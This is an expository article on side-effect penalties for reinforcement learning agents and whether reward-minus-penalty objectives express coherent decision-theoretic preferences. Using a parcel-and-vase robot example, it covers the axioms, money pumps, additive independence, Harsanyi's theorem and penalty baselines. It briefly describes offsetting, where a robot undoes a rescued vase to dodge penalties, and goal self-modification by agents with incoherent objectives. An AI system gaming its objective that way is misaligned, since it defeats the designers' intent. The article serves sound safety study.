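# Side-effect penalties for reinforcement learning agents and whether they fit coherent preferences

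## What is a side-effect penalty, and what would make preferences coherent?

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, is a term that designers subtract from a reinforcement learning agent's reward so that the agent does its task without needless changes to its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from experience which behaviour brings it the most reward. The penalty grows with the agent's unneeded effect on its environment. A penalty may do well in a test and still fail to express coherent preferences in the decision-theoretic sense. Incoherent preferences conflict with each other, so an agent that has them can end up paying for something it already had, or have a reason to rewrite its own goal.

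### A robot, a parcel and a vase

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for delivering a parcel to a desk across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and a slightly longer path goes round it. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will go straight through it to save a few steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same example, with a box instead of a parcel. It argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

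Penalizing the robot for breaking vases protects only the vases. The robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed a general penalty on "change to the environment", which they called an impact regularizer. They thought it might work for two reasons. First, the present state of a room may already reflect what people want, so unplanned changes tend to be for the worse. Second, side effects are similar across very different tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one good penalty might work for many tasks. They also acknowledged that the penalty is a proxy for the real concern, which is harm to other people's interests, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

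Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, but eggs that a robot has to break to make an omelette are not.

The worry is older than these papers. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a program that is ordered to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed constraints rather than a subtracted penalty: "dont-disturb" conditions, which override the user's order, and "restore" conditions, which the program re-establishes afterwards unless the order itself rules that out. They considered a utility function but preferred constraints, partly because searching for the best plan might force the agent to examine every plan. The penalty function came later. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics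 of reduced impact* (2012) compared two probability distributions over future worlds, one with the AI running and one without it. Taylor et al. (2016) listed impact measures among eight research topics. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the whole goal as U = u − μR, where u is the utility of the task, R the penalty for impact and μ a scaling factor.

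### The decision process and the penalty formula

Researchers usually model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. A state s fully describes one moment, including where the robot and the parcel are and whether the vase is whole. In each state the robot picks an action a, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. Many models also include a no-op, the action of doing nothing.

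A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent that knows its Q-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

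Suppose delivery gives a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the path through the vase takes five steps while the detour takes nine. The short path then has a Q-value of 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5, and the detour has one of about 9.1. The gap is small, but the robot takes the short path because nothing in the reward penalizes breaking the vase. If breaking the vase at the third step incurs a one-time penalty of 6, the short path's Q-value drops to about 3.7 and the robot takes the detour.

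Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most of the published proposals:

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R(s) is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline b is the state that the formula compares with the actual state, such as the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The deviation measure d is the distance between them. The penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much task reward one unit of deviation cancels. Naiff and Goel (2023) added in *Low-impact agency* that, in practice, the agent needs a model of the world, because it has to predict an action's effect before it can count that effect.

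The weight λ sets how much task reward is needed to offset one unit of deviation. Suppose one broken vase counts as one unit, the measure ignores the parcel, and furniture blocks the detour. With λ = 6, the robot delivers the parcel and breaks the vase, for a total of 10 − 6 = 4. With λ = 12, the same trip would total −2, so the robot stays where it is and gets 0. Whatever the weight, a large enough task reward would outweigh the penalty for the damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have an upper bound that the agent can approach fairly easily, while R has no upper bound.

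### The four axioms

The standard test of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their axioms concern preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over some set of possible results. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B for indifference, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms in this form:

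- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. The agent can rank every pair, if only as a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. If a whole vase beats a broken one, then a 30% chance of the whole vase beats a 30% chance of the broken one, provided that the other 70% is the same in both lotteries.
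- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. No result is so good or so bad that suitable odds cannot balance it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so its scale and origin are arbitrary. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

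For the parcel and the vase, let the utilities be these, with the whole trip treated as one choice and scored once, at the end:

| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 10 | 4 |
| Parcel undelivered | 0 | −6 |

The numbers represent attitudes to risk. A lottery with a 62.5% chance of the best result and a 37.5% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 6.25 − 2.25 = 4, so it is exactly as good as a sure delivery with a broken vase. Adding 6 to every entry and dividing by 16 changes the four utilities to 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0 but leaves every choice unchanged. The zero in the original table is therefore arbitrary, but ratios of differences are meaningful. In both versions, breaking the vase lowers utility by six-tenths of the amount that delivery raises it.

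In the table, breaking the vase lowers the value by 6 whether or not the parcel arrives, so a reward of 10 for delivery and a penalty of 6 for breakage reproduce all four entries. The four axioms do not guarantee this without a further condition, additive independence. It requires that the agent be indifferent between any two lotteries with the same probability of delivery and the same probability of breakage, regardless of how often the two occur together.

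Of the four axioms, completeness has been openly disputed as a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that an agent need not have a judgement on every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps without violating the other requirements, especially transitivity.

### Money pumps

The best-known defence of the axioms is that agents who violate them can be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers contract A (a full professorship at $5,000) to B (an associate professorship at $5,500), B to C (an assistant professorship at $6,000), and C to A. A dean who knows this charges the professor $20 each time to trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. The professor ends up with A again and is $60 poorer. The general claim of a money-pump argument is that otherwise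 rational agents who violate the axiom in question would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face.

That last condition matters because a professor who sees all three offers coming can stop early. A better version puts the payment first. The dean offers to let the professor keep A for a fee now. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the professor refuses again, the professor will choose between A and C. Reasoning backwards, the professor would choose C over A at the last step, and so would take B at the middle step to avoid ending up with C. The first choice is therefore between paying to keep A and ending up with B. Since the professor prefers A to B by more than a small fee, the professor pays, although three refusals would have kept A for nothing.

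*Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes that the theorems people usually cite show that violating these axioms exposes an agent to losses. The post is right about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which connects the axioms with a utility function but doesn't mention losses. The case that rationality requires the axioms has to rest on the money-pump arguments, which need their own premises, notably that only the options still open should guide the choice at each step.

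### Preferences over which objects?

The professor in the money pump could reply that "A with the fee, when I could have kept A" is different from and worse than "A with the fee", and may rank it below B. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that if agents may draw such distinctions without limit, no sequence of choices violates an axiom, since a finer description always removes the conflict. It proposes treating two results as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That rule or some other is necessary, because preferences are coherent or incoherent only relative to a stated set of objects. Different authors choose different sets. Bowling and colleagues, for example, use whole histories of observations and actions.

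A robot's preferences can be over any of three sets that matter for side-effect penalties. The coarsest contains only outcomes, such as the four cells of the table. With preferences over this set, the robot must value a broken vase the same whether the robot or a cat broke it. A richer set contains pairs of an action and its outcome, so the robot may also care whether it was the one that broke the vase.

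Some penalties depend on more than the action and its outcome. Suppose the robot takes the short path, smashes the vase and delivers the parcel in each of two rooms. In the first room, the vase would otherwise have stood safe for years, while in the second, a cat was about to push it off its stand. The action and the outcome are identical, yet a penalty that compares the result with the no-op is 6 in the first room and 0 in the second, so the totals are 4 and 10. No utility function over action-outcome pairs can give both totals. The preferences would have to be over potential outcomes, meaning the full list of what would happen under each available action, only one of which ever comes about.

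If the baseline b is fixed, R(s) − λ·d(s, b) assigns one number to each final state. An agent that maximises the expected value of that number in a single choice satisfies all four axioms on lotteries over those states. The agent can violate the axioms when the baseline depends on the situation or on the agent's own past, or when the penalty applies to probabilities instead of results.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged the problem with probabilities. They wrote that their R is a penalty the AI calculates from its own probability estimates, not a utility function, and that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. One of their measures conflicts with the axioms. It takes the largest gap, over all coarse descriptions of the world, between the probability of that description with the AI switched on and with it off. Suppose that without the robot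 a hall lamp would be on or off with equal chance, and that the lamp makes no difference to the task. A robot that makes sure the lamp is on, or makes sure it is off, incurs a penalty of one half. A robot that sets the lamp by tossing a coin incurs none. The agent is therefore indifferent between "on" and "off" but strictly prefers a coin toss between them, which violates the independence axiom.

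Lindner and colleagues assume that the true reward has one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment in general. They treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the second part. On that view, the task reward minus the penalty only has to approximate someone's preference closely enough. The question is therefore whether, for a stated set of objects, R − λ·d is the utility function of some preference that satisfies the four axioms, an approximation to such a function, or a way of steering the agent that corresponds to no coherent preference.

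## When can preferences over actions and outcomes be written as a sum?

For the parcel and the vase, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 6 reproduced all four utilities. Any utility function can be split this way if both terms may depend on everything, since a designer can pick any reward and let the penalty make up the difference. The split is meaningful only if the reward depends on the task and the penalty on something else, such as the vase or the robot's own action. Decision theorists call such separate aspects of a result its attributes, and they have worked out which preferences an agent can express by scoring each attribute and adding the scores.

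Sums are popular partly because they require few numbers. A utility function over ten yes-or-no attributes may need a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, while an additive function needs only one per attribute and a starting value. A sum also suits designers who hope, as Amodei and colleagues did, to reuse one penalty for many tasks, because the penalty for breaking a vase is then the same however the task turns out.

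### Ranking results that are certain

Suppose first that the robot knows what each action will lead to, so that only its ranking of sure results matters. In a sum, an attribute on which two results agree adds the same amount to both, so it cannot affect which is better. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, calls this property coordinate independence. The robot's preferences about the parcel and the vase have this property, because it prefers an intact vase whether or not the parcel is delivered, and prefers delivery whether or not the vase is broken. For two attributes with two levels each, coordinate independence guarantees that the preferences can be written as a sum.

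This condition is not enough when there are more levels. Suppose the robot can deliver up to three parcels and leave up to three vases standing, and that it ranks nine of the possible results as follows. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | 1 vase standing | 2 vases standing | 3 vases standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parcel | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 parcels | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 parcels | 3 | 6 | 7 |

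More parcels are always better, and so are more vases, so the ranking is coordinate independent, but no sum fits it. One parcel with two vases ties with two parcels and one vase, so in any sum the second parcel must be worth as much as the second vase. Two parcels with three vases tie with three parcels and two vases, so the third parcel must be worth as much as the third vase. One parcel with three vases would then have to tie with three parcels and one vase, but the table gives them different values, 4 and 3.

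The ranking violates the Thomsen condition, which requires that if (a, t) ~ (b, s) and (b, u) ~ (c, t), then (a, u) ~ (c, s). This is one of a family called cancellation conditions, because if each indifference is written as an equation between sums, b and t cancel when the two equations are added. Wakker's theorem for two attributes is that a ranking has a continuous additive representation exactly when it is complete, transitive, continuous and coordinate independent and satisfies the Thomsen condition. The theorem assumes that both attributes matter and that each varies without gaps, as minutes of delay do. For attributes with finitely many levels, the exact conditions form an infinite sequence of axioms, and Wakker notes that there is no straightforward way to test them.

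The economist Gérard Debreu approached such sums through geometry in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, republished in 2013). He relied on a result about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane, which G. Thomsen had proved first. On a graph with parcels on the horizontal axis and vases on the vertical axis, results with equally many parcels lie on vertical lines, results with equally many vases lie on horizontal lines, and equally good results lie on curves. A sum exists if stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn all the curves into parallel straight lines. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently arrived at the same theory in 1964, using algebra. It is called conjoint measurement because it measures two quantities jointly from a ranking of their combinations. This suits side effects because disturbances, unlike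 lengths, can't be laid end to end to measure their total.

With a third attribute the Thomsen condition is no longer needed as a separate assumption, because the third attribute can serve as a measuring rod. Let the charge left in the robot's battery matter too, and write each result as (parcels, vases, charge). Call the present charge L, and let H be the higher charge that exactly makes up for one parcel, so that (1, 1, H) ~ (2, 1, L). Independence means the same trade is fair at any number of vases. Now take the two ties from the table, both at charge L:

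- (1, 2, L) ~ (2, 1, L), and (2, 1, L) ~ (1, 1, H). So the second vase is worth the step from L to H as well, at any number of parcels.
- (2, 3, L) ~ (3, 2, L). Trading a parcel for charge on the left gives (1, 3, H), and trading a vase for charge on the right gives (3, 1, H).

Hence (1, 3, H) ~ (3, 1, H), and by independence the tie holds at every charge. An agent that also cares about its battery in this way therefore cannot have the ranking in the table. The argument works only if some charge exactly offsets a parcel, which is one reason the theorems assume attributes without gaps.

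Independence must hold here for groups of attributes as well as single ones. *Separability*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, describes a tenant who prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This tenant may still always prefer the larger or cheaper of two otherwise identical flats. No sum can represent these preferences, because the ranking of size and location together depends on the price. For a side-effect penalty, a designer who scores the parcel, the vase and the walls separately has three attributes and needs only this stronger independence. A designer who combines all damage into one attribute has two, and also needs the Thomsen condition.

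A sum can count some units more than others. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, describe a shopper who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but three of each to six pairs of trousers. A sum can represent this if each further pair of trousers adds less value than the last. Likewise, the tenth broken vase may add less to the penalty than the first if the deviation measure d is curved accordingly. The same theorems also cover sums over time steps or potential outcomes, with each step or outcome treated as an attribute.

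### Additive independence under risk

Fewer preferences can be written as a sum when an agent must rank lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of a sum turns it into a product without changing the ranking, so the two forms are equivalent under certainty. They are not equivalent under risk, because expected utilities must also rank the lotteries correctly. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) derive an additive scale from the assumption that adding the same unrelated outcome to two options never changes their ranking. They stress that this scale, unlike von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, does not rest on preferences over lotteries.

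An agent can rank sure results on an additive scale without maximising the scale's expected value. For example, a robot might rank sure results by the original scores of 10, 4, 0 and −6, but have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of the score plus 6. Its utilities are then 4, 3.16, 2.45 and 0. Its expected utility is 2 for a coin toss between the best and worst results, and about 2.8 for a coin toss between the two middle results. The robot therefore strictly prefers the second toss, although both give it the same chance of delivering the parcel and the same chance of breaking the vase. A reward for delivery minus a penalty for breakage cannot represent this aversion to risk in the total score, because its expected value is the same for both tosses.

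Fishburn (1969), in *A Study of Independence in Multivariate Utility Theory*, studied independence conditions for preferences over probability distributions. The most relevant here is additive independence, which holds when preferences depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's values, not on how often values of different attributes occur together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state the theorem that attributes are additively independent if and only if the utility function is a sum with one term for each attribute.

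For two attributes the proof takes a few lines. Fix a level x₀ of one attribute and a level y₀ of the other. For any x and y, compare an even chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) with an even chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). Both lotteries give x and x₀ equal chances and y and y₀ equal chances, so additive independence makes them tie. Doubling their expected utilities gives

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

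So u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), with f(x) = u(x, y₀) and g(y) = u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀). Conversely, if u = f + g, then expected utility is the expected value of f plus the expected value of g, which depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's values taken separately. Unlike the theorems for choice under certainty, this one doesn't require a third attribute or that the attributes' values have no gaps.

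The original parcel-and-vase utilities pass. A coin toss between 10 (delivered, intact) and −6 (undelivered, broken) is worth 2, and so is one between 4 (delivered, broken) and 0 (undelivered, intact). Now let the parcel contain a replacement vase. Breaking the old vase matters less if the new one arrives, so "delivered, broken" rises from 4 to 9:

| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement delivered | 10 | 9 |
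| Replacement undelivered | 0 | −6 |

The coin toss between 10 and −6 is still worth 2, but the one between 9 and 0 is worth 4.5. A sum would make the two tosses equal in value, so no sum fits. A sum can still represent the ranking of the four sure results, because their order has not changed and the old reward of 10 and penalty of 6 still produce it.

That agreement can mislead a designer who tests the robot only on sure results. Suppose one path always breaks the vase and gets the replacement to the desk half the time. Under the new table, the path is worth (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5, more than the 0 for staying put with the vase intact. Under the old reward and penalty, the path is worth (4 − 6)/2 = −1, so the robot stays put.

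Two attributes can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Bacchus and Grove's example, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. If the four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the agent is equally likely to have both or neither, it is 5/2. The agent therefore prefers health and wealth to come together, even though each has a probability of one half in both cases. The owner of the vase prefers the opposite, since a delivered replacement is most useful when the old vase is broken.

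*Separability* suggests that if an agent's preferences over lists of attributes are not separable, the lists may leave out something basic that the agent cares about. Here, the owner might care about having a vase in the room, whether old or new. If we start from −6 and add 10 for the delivery, 1 if the old vase survives, and 5 if the room has any vase, the totals are 10, 9, 0 and −6, as in the table. But the three attributes cannot vary independently, because if a new vase is delivered, the room must have a vase.

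### Products and interactions

Utility independence is a much weaker condition than additive independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the agent's ranking of lotteries over it does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The replacement vase example satisfies this condition in both directions, since the owner always prefers a better chance that the old vase survives and always prefers a better chance of delivery. Health and wealth satisfy it too. Bacchus and Grove list the consequences of utility independence, taking the results from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

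| What the agent's preferences satisfy | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|
| Additive independence | A sum, with one term per attribute |
| Utility independence of every set of attributes from the rest | Either a sum or a product plus a constant |
| Utility independence of each single attribute from the rest | Multilinear: a sum that may also include products of the single-attribute terms |

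For two attributes, the conditions in the second and third rows are equivalent. The replacement-vase utilities are 12 minus the product of two factors. The first factor is 1 if the replacement arrives and 6 if it does not, and the second is 2 if the old vase survives and 3 if it breaks. The best result therefore has utility 12 − 1 × 2 = 10, and the worst has 12 − 6 × 3 = −6. If x is 1 when the replacement arrives and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 when the old vase survives and 0 otherwise, the same utility is −6 + 15x + 6y − 5xy. The last term is the interaction, which measures how far the utility is from a sum of separate values for the replacement and the old vase.

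With three attributes, a multilinear function can represent preferences that a product cannot. Suppose the owner also gives 2 points for a closed door, whatever happens to the vases. Each attribute on its own is still utility independent of the others, but the parcel and the door as a pair are not utility independent of the old vase. A closed door is worth more than a one-in-six chance of delivery if the old vase is intact (2 points against 10/6), but less if it is broken (2 against 15/6). So a multilinear function represents these preferences, but neither a sum nor a product does. The door alone can still have its own additive penalty, because the utility is the sum of a term for the parcel and the vase together and a term for the door. A designer might therefore subtract a fixed penalty for an open door but not for a broken vase.

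The multilinear form is flexible, but with ten attributes it can need as many as 1,023 coefficients. Bacchus and Grove prefer a compromise, conditional additive independence, under which two attributes, X and Y, are additively independent once a third, Z, is fixed, so the utility function has the form f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y). For example, suppose Z is whether movers will clear the room tomorrow. The value of a delivery and the penalty for a broken vase may both depend on Z, but they don't interact once Z is fixed, so the robot can subtract the penalty from the value.

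### When the action is an attribute

A penalty can also depend on the robot's action instead of the outcome. The utility of an action-outcome pair is then u(a, o) = v(o) − c(a), where v scores the outcome and c is the penalty for the action. By the theorem above, this form is correct exactly when action and outcome are additively independent, which requires the penalty for an action to be the same whatever the outcome.

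People often judge differently. Suppose the robot can squeeze past the vase or wait at the door, and that a cat in the room may break the vase even if the robot waits. A designer might give these utilities:

| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | −4 |
| Robot squeezes past | −1 | −10 |

The designer subtracts 1 when the robot squeezes past, even if no harm results, and penalizes a broken vase more if the robot was next to it when it broke. A lottery with equal chances of "squeezes past, broken" and "waits, intact" is worth −5. One with equal chances of "squeezes past, intact" and "waits, broken" is worth −2.5. Each action and each outcome has probability 1/2 in both lotteries, so any sum v(o) − c(a) would have the same expected value for both and cannot represent these preferences.

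A more general form does. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used it in 1983, in their analysis of contracts between a principal and an agent:

u(a, o) = G(a) + K(a)·V(o), with K(a) > 0

In the example, let V be 0 for an intact vase and −1 for a broken one. Waiting has G = 0 and K = 4, and squeezing past has G = −1 and K = 9. G is the penalty for the action itself, and K is the weight on the outcome when that action leads to it.

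Preferences take this form when outcomes are utility independent of actions, meaning that the agent ranks lotteries over outcomes the same way whichever action it takes. For each fixed action a, the function u(a, ·) represents the agent's ranking of outcome lotteries. If that ranking is the same for every action, all these functions are positive affine transformations of a single function V, because a utility function is unique up to such transformations. G(a) and K(a) are the constant and the multiplier for action a. Bacchus and Grove state the same result for attributes in general.

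With two outcomes the condition is weak, because it only requires the designer to prefer an intact vase to a broken one after every action. It is more demanding with three outcomes. Suppose the designer prefers a certainly chipped vase to an even chance of an intact or shattered one if the robot has squeezed past, but prefers the gamble if the robot has waited. Then the form G + K·V cannot represent these preferences, and neither can any sum.

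This form reduces to a sum only if K is the same for all actions. Because the agent already satisfies utility independence, this can be tested with one comparison for each action other than a reference action, such as waiting. The test uses two outcomes, one better than the other. An action has the same K as waiting if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries: an even chance of that action with the better outcome or waiting with the worse one, and an even chance of that action with the worse outcome or waiting with the better one. If actions are also utility independent of outcomes, the function can differ from a sum only by one interaction term, so a single comparison is enough for the whole function, provided that its two actions differ in value. Ranking the actions in the same order for every outcome is not enough. The designer in the example prefers waiting to squeezing past whether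 or not the vase breaks, but those preferences still can't be written as a sum.

### Combinations that cannot occur

These theorems usually assume that preferences cover every combination of attribute values. Wakker assumes a ranking of every combination of levels, and Bacchus and Grove define the set of states as all combinations of the attributes' values. The philosopher John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. It is questionable for actions and outcomes because actions cause outcomes. A robot that stands still does not deliver its parcel, so the pair "did nothing, parcel delivered" never occurs, and it is unclear what it would mean to prefer a coin toss involving that pair.

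One reply is that many such pairs are impossible only in a particular room. In the case of "did nothing, parcel delivered", a colleague could carry the parcel to the desk while the robot stands still. The transition rule of the decision process determines what follows from an action, and the utility function assigns a value to it, so a designer can value a pair that cannot occur in the present room. This reply does not help with contradictory pairs, such as "did nothing" and "the robot broke the vase". The more an outcome's description includes about how it came about, the more pairs in the grid are contradictory.

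Another reply uses only preferences over possible pairs. For finitely many pairs, a utility function on the possible ones has the form v(o) − c(a) if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries over possible pairs that give each action the same probability and each outcome the same probability. The difference between two such lotteries is an array of numbers, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, in which every row and column adds up to zero. By linear algebra, if a function's total weighted by the array's entries is zero for every such array, the function is a row term plus a column term.

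This reply may leave the condition with nothing to test. Suppose that in the robot's room the short path always delivers the parcel and breaks the vase, the detour always delivers it with the vase intact, and staying put does neither. Each outcome comes from only one action, so two different lotteries can't give the same chances to every action and every outcome, and any three utilities can be written as a sum. The designer could subtract 6 for taking the short path or 6 for a broken vase, and the robot would behave the same way. The two penalties can differ in another room, where a cat may break the vase or the short path is empty. The repair of the replacement-vase table has the same weakness. It was bound to fit because it uses a starting value and three scores to match four possible results.

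The objection therefore shows that preferences over what can happen in one environment may not determine which part of the sum belongs to the action and which to the outcome, but it does not show that a sum is incoherent. A designer who wants the penalty to carry over to new rooms has to decide how to divide the sum by judging action-outcome pairs that never occur in the first room.

### Harsanyi's theorem

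In 1955, John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum in another way, in a theorem about individuals and society that *Separability* sets out. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall ranking of what is better does too. It also assumes that the overall ranking satisfies the Pareto condition: if everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good, and if someone prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is better. The individual utilities can then be scaled so that overall utility is their sum.

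In the robot example, the people could be the recipient, who wants the parcel, and the owner of the room, who wants nothing disturbed. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for the recipient and the same for the owner, the Pareto condition implies that they must tie overall. Overall expected utility therefore depends only on the recipient's and owner's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages all three expected utilities in the same proportion, and a function that preserves every such average is a weighted sum plus a constant. The second half of the Pareto condition allows both weights to be positive. Dividing by the recipient's weight and counting the owner's losses as positive gives the familiar form, reward minus λ times penalty.

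This argument uses only lotteries over results that can occur, so it avoids the impossible pairs. The sum follows mainly from the Pareto condition. If the recipient cares only about the parcel and the owner only about the old vase, the condition makes any two lotteries equally good when they have the same chance of delivery and the same chance of breakage, which is additive independence. The theorem is more flexible when people care about the whole result. For example, an owner who would be glad of a replacement vase can have a utility of −1 if the old one breaks and the new one arrives, −6 if the old one breaks and nothing arrives, and 0 otherwise. Adding 10 for the recipient gives the replacement-vase table exactly. However, the penalty now depends on what is in the parcel, so the designer can no longer use one penalty for many tasks.

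*Separability* objects that the Pareto condition makes people's preferences the only thing that matters. If anything else counts, such as rights or the suffering of animals, one option may be better than another even though everyone is indifferent between them. A robot that weighs only the recipient's preferences against the owner's has no reason to spare the cat unless one of them minds. The condition also rules out caring about whether people benefit at the same time. Suppose one option gives an even chance that both people get what they want or neither does, and another gives an even chance that only the recipient does or only the owner does. Each person has a 50% chance under both options, so if each cares only about getting what they want, the condition ranks the options equally. Someone who thinks it worse for both to be disappointed at once will disagree.

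### What the penalty weight measures

A ranking of sure results gives little information about λ if the attributes have few levels. With a reward of 10 for delivery and one unit of deviation for a broken vase, any λ between 0 and 10 puts the four results in the same order. Attributes without gaps allow much finer comparisons. As Wakker notes, the additive representation is then unique up to a common unit and a starting point, so λ is an exchange rate between task and deviation. It determines how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one more scratch on the wall, but not how much risk of a scratch is acceptable.

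Under additive independence, preferences over gambles determine λ. With the original utilities, delivering for certain but breaking the vase is worth 4, the same as a 40% chance of delivering with the vase intact either way. Breaking the vase for certain is therefore as bad as a 60% risk of failing to deliver, so λ is 60% of the reward. A designer could ask someone for that percentage directly. If the answer changes when the question is about a trip on which the parcel never arrives, the preferences are not additive and no single λ is right, as in the replacement-vase example, where the old vase is worth 1 with the delivery and 6 without it.

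In Harsanyi's approach, λ sets the relative weight of losses to different people, or different concerns, each measured on its own scale. If a weight of 6 represents the overall preferences when the owner's utility runs from 0 to −1, a weight of 0.6 represents the same preferences when that utility is rescaled to run from 0 to −10. The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but not that they are fair. *Separability* notes that the theorem's premises allow one person's preferences to determine the overall ranking almost entirely. They allow both a robot that sacrifices the room for a slightly faster delivery and one that never leaves its charger. To choose between them, the designer has to judge how much the owner's loss matters compared with the recipient's.

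## How do the proposed penalties measure side effects?

The weight λ converts units of deviation into units of task reward, so its meaning depends on what counts as one unit of deviation. Designers define that unit by choosing a baseline b and a deviation measure d. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that any baseline can be combined with any deviation measure. They subtract the penalty at every step, so a deviation that lasts ten steps can incur ten times the total penalty of one that lasts a single step.

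### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start, so it depends on the starting state and the time. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing, so it depends on the previous state.

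Suppose a cat will push the vase off its stand at the second step unless the robot moves the vase to a shelf at the first. Let the deviation be 1 if the vase is broken in either the actual state or the baseline but not both, and 0 otherwise.

| Baseline | Robot does nothing | Robot moves the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 at every step from the second | 0 |
| Inaction since the start | 0 | 1 at every step from the second |
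| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot can lower its penalty by stopping the cat. This is called interference, and it also gives the robot an incentive to prevent events that people want, such as someone eating a meal. The inaction baseline removes that incentive but penalizes the robot for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. A robot whose task was to rescue the vase could then collect its reward and put the vase back in the cat's way to avoid further penalties, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot at most once for each action and never for doing nothing.

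Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what already suits people's purposes. For the starting-state baseline, this is the present state of the world, and for the inaction baseline, it is the processes already under way. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the probability of the AI never being turned on is more than zero. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a no-op with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The two definitions can give different results because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's presence can affect its surroundings. For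 example, a robot standing idle in a doorway blocks a cat that could have entered the room if the robot had never arrived.

### Inaction rollouts

In the table, the stepwise baseline gives a deviation of 0 when the robot moves the vase, although the move decides whether the vase survives. The difference appears only at the second step, and by then the baseline also contains an intact vase on a shelf. The penalty can miss harm for the same reason. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later, the baseline already includes the fall, because the vase would fall even if the robot did nothing more.

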